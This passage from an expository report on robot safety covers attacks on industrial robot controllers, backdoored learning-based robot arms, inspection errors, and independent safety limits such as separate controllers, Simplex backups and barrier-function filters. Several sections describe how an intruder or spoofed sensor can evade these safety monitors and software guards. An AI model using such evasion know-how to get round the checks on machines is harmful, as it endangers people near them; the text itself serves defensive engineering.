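In another test, the researchers changed the operator's screen to show the motors as off when they were on, which could lead someone to step within reach of a moving arm. An intruder who alters a robot's work might therefore also alter the robot's reports of that work.

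ABB fixed the main software flaws that the team reported, but later research suggests that the wider problem remains. *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming*, from Trend Micro, found that a properly configured safety system makes damaging movements difficult, but an attacker can still cause small unintended ones. This is to be expected because these systems are meant to keep the arm from hitting people, and a 2-millimetre error does not endanger anyone in the room.

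Like language-model planners, factory robots that learn their movements from demonstrations can carry backdoors. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested hidden triggers in two arms that sorted objects and put them in boxes. The arms worked correctly in at least 80% of normal runs and did the wrong thing about as often when the trigger was present.

### When the robot changes nothing

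A robot that only inspects equipment can also contribute to a disaster. If it reports that a cracked wind turbine blade is sound, nobody repairs the crack, and the wind damages the blade further.

This could happen without an attacker. The energy company Boralex tested an AI system from SkyVisor on 49 turbine inspections. According to Windtech International, the system found 60 more critical defects than the usual manual methods and classified defects correctly 95 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, it would have misclassified about 37 of the 742 defects in the trial. Mistaking a scratch for a crack wastes a visit, but mistaking a crack for a scratch could lead to the loss of a blade. DNV, a company that certifies energy equipment, has proposed a common way to evaluate such systems (*Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)*).

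Accurate pictures can also mislead because cameras do not detect cracks beneath the surface, missing glue or the true quality of earlier repairs, as an article in PES points out. The article promotes a product for inspecting the inside of blades, so its author has an interest in making this claim, but EPFL's *AI-driven method helps improve quality assurance for wind turbines* also describes factory checks that cover only limited areas of the surface.

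Repeating the inspection every year may not help, because the same software can make the same mistake about the same crack each time, just as two identical sensors can fail in the same way.

Sometimes the robot records the defect and people overlook it. In May 2021 inspectors found a large crack in a main steel beam of a motorway bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis. A drone had filmed the crack two years earlier, but nobody had acted on it. Largely by luck, nobody was hurt, but the bridge closed for nearly three months.

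These cases weaken the distinction between physical machines and information devices. A false all-clear causes harm because nobody acts, much like the London blood test results that arrived too late.

The distinction still helps in deciding what to do about a mistake. A false inspection report does the blade no harm in itself, and a second inspection can correct it at any time before the blade fails. After a bad repair, a second inspection can only discover the problem, and somebody then has to redo the work. The worst arrangement is for the robot that repairs a blade to be the only source of information about whether the repair is good.

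### Checking the work

People normally isolate dangerous equipment before repairing it. In the boiler house, a technician would close the steam valve, padlock it, release the remaining pressure and check that none is left. The same precautions work for a robot, provided that the padlock is a physical one that the robot's software can't open. Isolation protects everyone nearby during the job, but it doesn't protect against a leak four months later, because the steam is turned back on when the job is finished.

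Shutting down the equipment also isn't always an option. CISBOT works inside mains that are still carrying gas, and LineScout works on live power lines. Utilities want such robots in large part because they avoid a shutdown, so the other checks have to be stricter.

Records of the work are easy to keep, but their usefulness depends on what the robot measures. In the steam pipe example, the torque record was perfect even though the bolts were ruined. If the robot had also recorded how far each nut turned after it became snug, the greased nuts would have stood out, because they would have turned at least two-thirds further than expected. This check catches honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls the robot could falsify both measurements, so at least one should come from a separate instrument. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) proposes using a camera to work out what a factory robot is actually doing,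 since attackers can replace the robot's own position data with false or old readings.

A separate inspection of finished work is most valuable when a robot repeats the same job many times. PES describes internal blade damage that shows up only three or four years into a turbine's life. If a bad repair took three years to show, a company that did 1,500 repairs a year could make the same mistake 4,500 times before the first one became visible. Suppose instead that somebody promptly inspects a share s of the repairs, and that each inspection has a probability q of finding the fault. The average number of repairs before the first discovery is

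1 / (s q)

If the inspector checks one repair in 20 and finds the fault 80 per cent of the time, the fault is found after an average of 25 repairs. If the fault affects only one repair in 50, the average rises to 1,250, still much better than 4,500. The inspection method must be able to detect the fault. Photographing a finished coating, for example, would not reveal a problem in the filler beneath it.

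The owner should choose the inspector, because the company that did the repair has a reason to find nothing wrong. Owners may also have to do much of the security work. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains that manufacturers' lack of accountability leaves this work to their customers.

The strictest control is to require a person's permission before each step that can't be undone. Most steps don't need it, since a robot can move its arm back or take another photograph. On the steam pipe, workers usually tighten the bolts in several rounds, so permission could come before the last one. On a turbine blade, it could come before sanding, which removes material, and again before coating, which hides the filler. Aerones (2026) gives an average of 4 hours 40 minutes per blade at Dainville, including time for the materials to set. Two five-minute pauses would add less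 than 4 per cent.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees only what the robot's own software displays. Quarta and colleagues suggest wiring a switch directly to the controller and requiring an operator to press it before a critical change, such as turning on the motors. They also recommend digitally signing the files that contain safety settings so that the controller can reject altered ones. Neither measure would have caught the greased bolts, because that required someone who knew about the grease.

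### The people the robots replace

These checks take time and money, and if they made the robots too expensive, people would have to do the work again. Offshore inspections may still require divers, and technicians work on towers in strong wind and poor visibility, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *The Next Bottleneck In Offshore Wind Isn't Installation. It's Maintenance* (2026). The EU-funded AEROSUB project is developing drones, boats and underwater robots to take over some of these tasks.

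If all three blades on each of Dainville's 12 onshore turbines needed repair, the robot's work took roughly 168 hours. A two-person rope team working at the same speed would have spent roughly 336 person-hours hanging beside the blades. The robot did not remove all the danger, because a crew still had to travel to the site and install it.

Manual repairs can also vary in quality, Tecnalia notes, partly because they depend on the weather and on scarce specialists. In a project description on the EU's research database CORDIS, the developers of a drone that lands on a blade to repair it promise uniform, documented results and no risk of falls. These results are planned, not measured, but a robot could plausibly have a lower defect rate than a tired person on a rope. Its defects are more likely to be alike, which makes a bad batch larger but also easier to trace.

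How thoroughly a repair should be checked depends on who would be harmed if it failed. At Fukushima the radiation would kill anyone who did the robots' job by hand, so a clumsy robot may well be the best choice. A turbine blade that fails will usually land in an empty field, so it makes little sense to put people on ropes just to make failure slightly less likely. Sealing a gas main from inside spares a crew from digging up the street, but the people who live there bear the risk if the seal fails. The seal should at least get a leak test that doesn't rely on the robot's own report.

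## Limits that do not depend on the main software

An independent leak test protects people even if the repair robot's report is false. Engineers can protect people from a machine's movements in a similar way. They assume that the main controller (the program that normally chooses the movements) is wrong or under an intruder's control, and ask what would still limit the harm.

This assumption is harsh, but testing can't yet make it unnecessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach, and recommends limits that act while the machine is running. A limit can be a piece of steel or a program, and the less it depends on software, the harder it is for an intruder or a bad update to remove.

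### Light bodies and weak motors

The most dependable protection is to make the machine too light and weak to do much harm. The drone rules of the European Union (2025) require drones in the lightest class to weigh under 250 grams, including their load, and to fly no faster than 19 metres per second (68 km/h) in level flight. A drone within these limits has at most about 45 J of kinetic energy in level flight.

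A software update can't make the drone heavier, but it might make it faster, because the rules don't say how the manufacturer must limit the speed. If the motors could drive the drone at 30 metres per second and only software held it back, altered software would raise its energy to about 112 J. Motors and propellers that can't drive it that fast would prevent this. Low gears can also limit a mule's speed, at least on level ground, because the battery's voltage limits how fast an electric motor turns.

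A weak motor can still push hard through low gears. If force is the main danger, the designer can add a clutch that slips above a set torque and needs no software.

These measures work only when the harmful energy comes from the machine itself. A light, weak robot can still open a steam valve or cause a bus to brake. Many jobs also require a heavy or strong machine. For example, a 250-gram drone cannot deliver a restaurant meal.

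### Stops, fences and tethers

A mechanical stop is a solid block that keeps a joint from turning too far. A fence keeps a machine in or people out. Both work whatever the software commands, if they are strong enough and the engineer correctly predicted where people would be. They have to be changed by hand, which is inconvenient for a factory that often rearranges its work but prevents a remote attacker from changing them.

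A tether limits a drone in much the same way. In the EU class for drones under 4 kg, the tether must be shorter than 50 metres and withstand at least ten times the drone's weight, or about 390 newtons for the heaviest. The rules do not require a drone tethered this way to protect its control link against unauthorised access or to have a planned response if the link fails.

A tether is reasonable if the main worry is that the drone will fly away. It is less reassuring for people nearby, because an intruder could still crash the drone anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square metres. A tethered drone also can't make deliveries, though it can film a building site.

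### A separate safety controller

A *safety controller* is a small computer with a single task, such as cutting the power to a mule's wheels when a laser scanner detects a person close ahead. It has its own sensors and its own connection to the brakes, and an outside assessor has usually certified it. Unlike a permanent speed limit, it lets the mule travel at full speed when nobody is near. But it protects people only if the scanner works, stopping is safe, and nobody has rewritten the controller's program.

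In 2017, the attackers behind the malicious program Triton rewrote such programs at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that they gained complete remote control of the plant's safety controllers. If the plant had then become dangerous, people could have died. But Triton contained programming errors. Several of the controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state.

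The separation did make the attack harder, because the attackers had to cross two networks and write Triton for one model of controller running particular versions of its software. Still, the plant was lucky that they made mistakes.

The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers in locked cabinets on an isolated network and regularly checking the physical keys that switch the controllers into programming mode. A key switch is a cheap and strong protection because no program can turn it, but staff have to remember to turn it back. Each legitimate update also requires a visit to the machine, which is a much larger burden for a company with 10,000 cars than for a plant with a few cabinets.

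EU drone classes C5 and C6, which cover drones of up to 25 kg, require the pilot to have a way to end the flight that does not depend on the autopilot. It must force the drone down and prevent the motors from driving it sideways. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *PART 17* contains the same rule for C6. A manufacturer can also sell a kit that converts an ordinary drone to class C5, but the kit must not change the drone's software.

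A drone keeps moving after its flight is ended. A C6 drone may fly at up to 50 metres per second. If it lost power at that speed and a height of 100 metres, it would travel about 226 metres horizontally before hitting the ground, ignoring air resistance. Its manual must therefore include the distance it is likely to travel after the flight is ended.

iTeh Standards' draft European standard *Aerospace series* covers how to test these devices but appears to leave out IT security. This could be a serious gap, since a stranger might use an unprotected receiver to bring the drone down.

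### A simple controller that takes over

Where a sudden stop is dangerous or unnecessary, a second controller can take over. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, the *Simplex architecture*, to work by Sha in 2001. The design combines a capable but unproven main controller with a simple backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine approaches danger, and can switch back afterwards. The backup may be slower or clumsier, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) acknowledges. A second copy of the main controller would perform better but protect less because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes, it would share the first copy's design faults.

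*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests such a design on a small wheeled rover. One circuit board ran two isolated systems. The first had internet access, a camera and a neural network that chose the speed and steering. The second had no internet access, and only it could read the lidar and command the motors. Its monitor capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was fairly near and at 1 metre per second when it was nearer. If the obstacle was closer still, the monitor stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

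In one test, the main controller commanded a speed of nearly 3 metres per second towards a wall, and the rover stopped short of it. In another, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an intruder by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover whenever it came too near the corridor walls, and the rover finished the 20-metre course.

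The imitation attack was mild, as the researchers acknowledge. It changed the commands but did not try to break through the software barrier between the two systems. Both systems also used distances from the same lidar, so one false reflection could mislead both. The team had to keep the side safety zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

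The US Air Force uses a similar backup for human pilots. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to fly into the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the company updated its figure later. According to Air Combat Command, the design rules allow the system to act only when needed to prevent a collision, so it hardly affects ordinary flying. But Auto GCAS was installed as a software update, and another update could remove or damage it.

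Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports on data from 98 million vehicles. The system reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists, by only 9 per cent. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the study counted cars as equipped even if the driver had turned the system off.

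The brakes are equally strong in both cases, so the difference probably comes from detection. A car ahead is large and usually moving the same way, while a pedestrian is small and may step out from behind a van. A backup can't prevent a crash unless its monitor detects the danger in time.

The United States plans to require both kinds of braking on new light vehicles, under a rule published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but in March 2026 the government was preparing to amend the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

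### A filter on every command

A *safety filter* is a program between the controller and the actuators that alters commands that would break a stated safety limit, changing them as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, whose value is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the safety limit.

Suppose that a robot is moving straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall and d_min the smallest distance the designer will accept. The barrier function is

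h = d − d_min

The filter allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If v is the robot's speed towards the wall, the rule is

v ≤ α (d − d_min)

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α at 1 per second and d_min at 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.3 when it is 0.8 metres away. If the main controller asks for 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the command alone at 2 metres and cuts it to 0.3 at 0.8 metres.

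If the robot always moves as fast as the rule allows, h after t seconds is

h(t) = h(0) e^(−αt)

This approaches zero but never reaches it, so the robot never comes within half a metre of the wall. The proof holds for any main controller, even a hostile one, as long as its commands must pass through the filter.

Now suppose that the sensor reads 1 metre too far. At a true distance of 0.8 metres, the filter receives 1.8 and permits 1.3 metres per second, over four times the correct limit. If the robot keeps to the permitted speed, it hits the wall about a second later at 0.5 metres per second. The filter's arithmetic is correct, but its guarantee applies to the reported distance, so it prevents a collision only if that distance is within the half-metre margin of the true one. An attacker who spoofs the lidar can therefore defeat the filter without changing its program.

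The brakes also limit how large α can be. A robot that follows the rule exactly has to slow down at a rate of α v. For a car at 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h) and α at 1 per second, that is 13.4 metres per second squared, more than twice what the car in the earlier braking example could manage. Its designer would have to reduce α to about 0.45 per second. The filter would then start to slow the car 30 metres before the minimum distance, although full braking takes only 15 metres. Even with α set as high as the brakes allow, this simple rule always doubles the distance needed to slow down, which is a real drawback in dense traffic.

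People, unlike walls, can move towards the robot. If a person 0.8 metres away walks towards it at 1 metre per second, and the rule lets the gap shrink by only 0.3 metres per second at that distance, the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres per second. If it is too slow or has a shelf behind it, no command satisfies the rule. *Can I join you?* (2026) presents a filter that keeps commands within the motors' limits and uses the last observed position of a nearby robot between updates. The paper describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

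### Filters on real robots

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at Unitree's Go2 robot dog and G1 humanoid. They compared a plain filter, which accounts only for the present moment, with one that plans a short way ahead and with a combination of the two. The table shows how often the robot avoided every ball.

| Test | Plain filter | Planning ahead | Both together |
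|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The percentages seem to come from about ten trials each, so small differences mean little. But the fall from 90 to 30 per cent for the plain filter is large, and 1.5 metres per second is only a brisk walking pace. The filter's mathematical model ignored the limits of the robot's motors, so it could command an escape the robot could not make. The test is hard because a ball does not step aside as a person usually would, though a running child might be no easier to avoid.

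In two robot tests, a simple safety margin made up for what the mathematics had left out. In *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), a drone explored a hall with obstacles for up to two minutes in each of three runs and touched nothing. In the third run, its centre came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, and because the drone's radius is 22 centimetres, only 3 centimetres of clearance remained. It had briefly broken the filter's limit, but the designers had set that limit at 35 centimetres to allow for such errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also credits a built-in buffer for a delivery robot's success in avoiding a pedestrian.

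The settings of these limits also matter. Tests on a real humanoid in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) showed that safety depended on a good choice of one constant. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that filters tuned for one task or place may fail in another.

A filter is also the easiest of these limits to remove, because it is an ordinary program and often runs on the same computer as the main controller. Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021), in *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*, placed guard programs inside robots' software to block dangerous messages between its parts. The guards worked on a real wheeled robot and hardly slowed it down. But the design relies on the operating system and core libraries being trustworthy, and an intruder who controls those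 can bypass the guards.

An update can also remove a software limit without any intruder. DJI (2025) explains that American pilots removed its compulsory no-fly zones by tapping a button to install an update. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards as well as software checks, which seems right for any machine that could seriously injure someone.

### What each machine lacks

The table gives a rough assessment of how far each limit is available for the four kinds of machine.

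| Limit | Drone | Mule | Maintenance robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass, weak motors | Only the smallest | Low speed, but often heavy | Often, but the equipment stores the energy | No |
| Stops, fences, tethers | On a tether or inside a net | In fenced warehouse lanes | Joint stops and padlocked valves | Only roadside barriers |
| Separate safety controller | Can end the flight | Can cut power to the wheels | Can stop the arm | Can brake |
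| Backup controller | Can land if the motors work | Can slow down or stop | Can withdraw the arm | Can brake, but pulling over is harder |
| Safety filter | Works in small tests | Works in small tests | Limits movement, not bad repairs | Needs accurate sensing far ahead |

A wheeled mule indoors can have nearly all of these protections, because it is slow and can usually stop without danger. On a public pavement, it can't be fenced in. A legged mule also can't rely on a simple power cut. A large drone is worse off because it is heavy, has no physical boundary unless its owner tethers it, and has a separate controller that can only choose where and how gently it comes down.

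Most of the limits on maintenance robots keep the arm from hitting people. None of these would have prevented the greased bolts from stretching, so the robots are less well protected than they appear. The padlocked valve is the main limit with a different purpose, but not every job allows one.

A self-driving car almost entirely lacks the two most independent limits, which are low weight and speed, and a barrier between the machine and people. It has to be heavy enough to protect its passengers and fast enough for traffic, and no fence separates it from a pedestrian on a crossing. Its remaining protections all depend on detecting the danger, so they can miss the same things as the main software. Car companies therefore have particularly good reason to give the emergency brakes their own sensors, preferably of a different kind from those the main software uses.

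### Limits that make a machine useless

One objection to strict limits is that they protect people by making the machine useless. A car that could not exceed walking pace would kill very few people, but hardly anybody would want one. If people then go back to driving cars or climbing wind turbines themselves, they may be in more danger than before.

The objection is strong against limits that apply all the time. Suppose a hospital mule has to travel 200 metres, with people nearby for 20 of them. At 2 metres per second, the trip takes 100 seconds. At a permanent limit of 0.25 metres per second, it takes more than 13 minutes, and the nurses will probably carry the medicines themselves. If the mule slows to 0.5 metres per second only near people, the trip takes 130 seconds. A loaded mule has 75 J of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second, compared with 1,200 J at 2 metres per second.

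The drawback of the second arrangement is that something has to detect the people. In general, a limit that applies only in certain conditions interferes less with the work but depends more on sensors and software. Designers can combine a loose physical limit with a strict conditional one. If gears hold the mule to 2 metres per second and the scanner fails, a collision involves at most 1,200 J on level ground, whereas it could involve 7,500 J if the motors could reach 5 metres per second.

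Conditional limits can still make a robot late. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested a camera-only filter on a real wheeled robot. The robot had fewer collisions, but it sometimes ran out of time because the filter slowed it in crowded places. A late meal is clearly better than a collision, but if a robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre, a delay can also do harm. The hospital might then give the robot a clear corridor instead of loosening the limit.

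Better design can sometimes reduce the conflict. In most of the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the combined filter avoided more balls than the plain one and disturbed the robot's intended movement less, because the robot could sidestep early instead of backing away at the last moment. Designers should therefore start with the robot's job when choosing a limit. A robot that only photographs gauges can do its job without an arm strong enough to turn a valve, so the arm can be left off.

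Limits that software can't alter become more valuable as a fleet grows. One bad update can remove a software speed limit from 10,000 mules overnight, but it can't change the gearing that limits their top speed. Heavy delivery drones and self-driving cars can't have much of this protection and still do their jobs. Their owners have to rely more on separate controllers, and on choosing routes and speeds that reduce the harm if those controllers fail.
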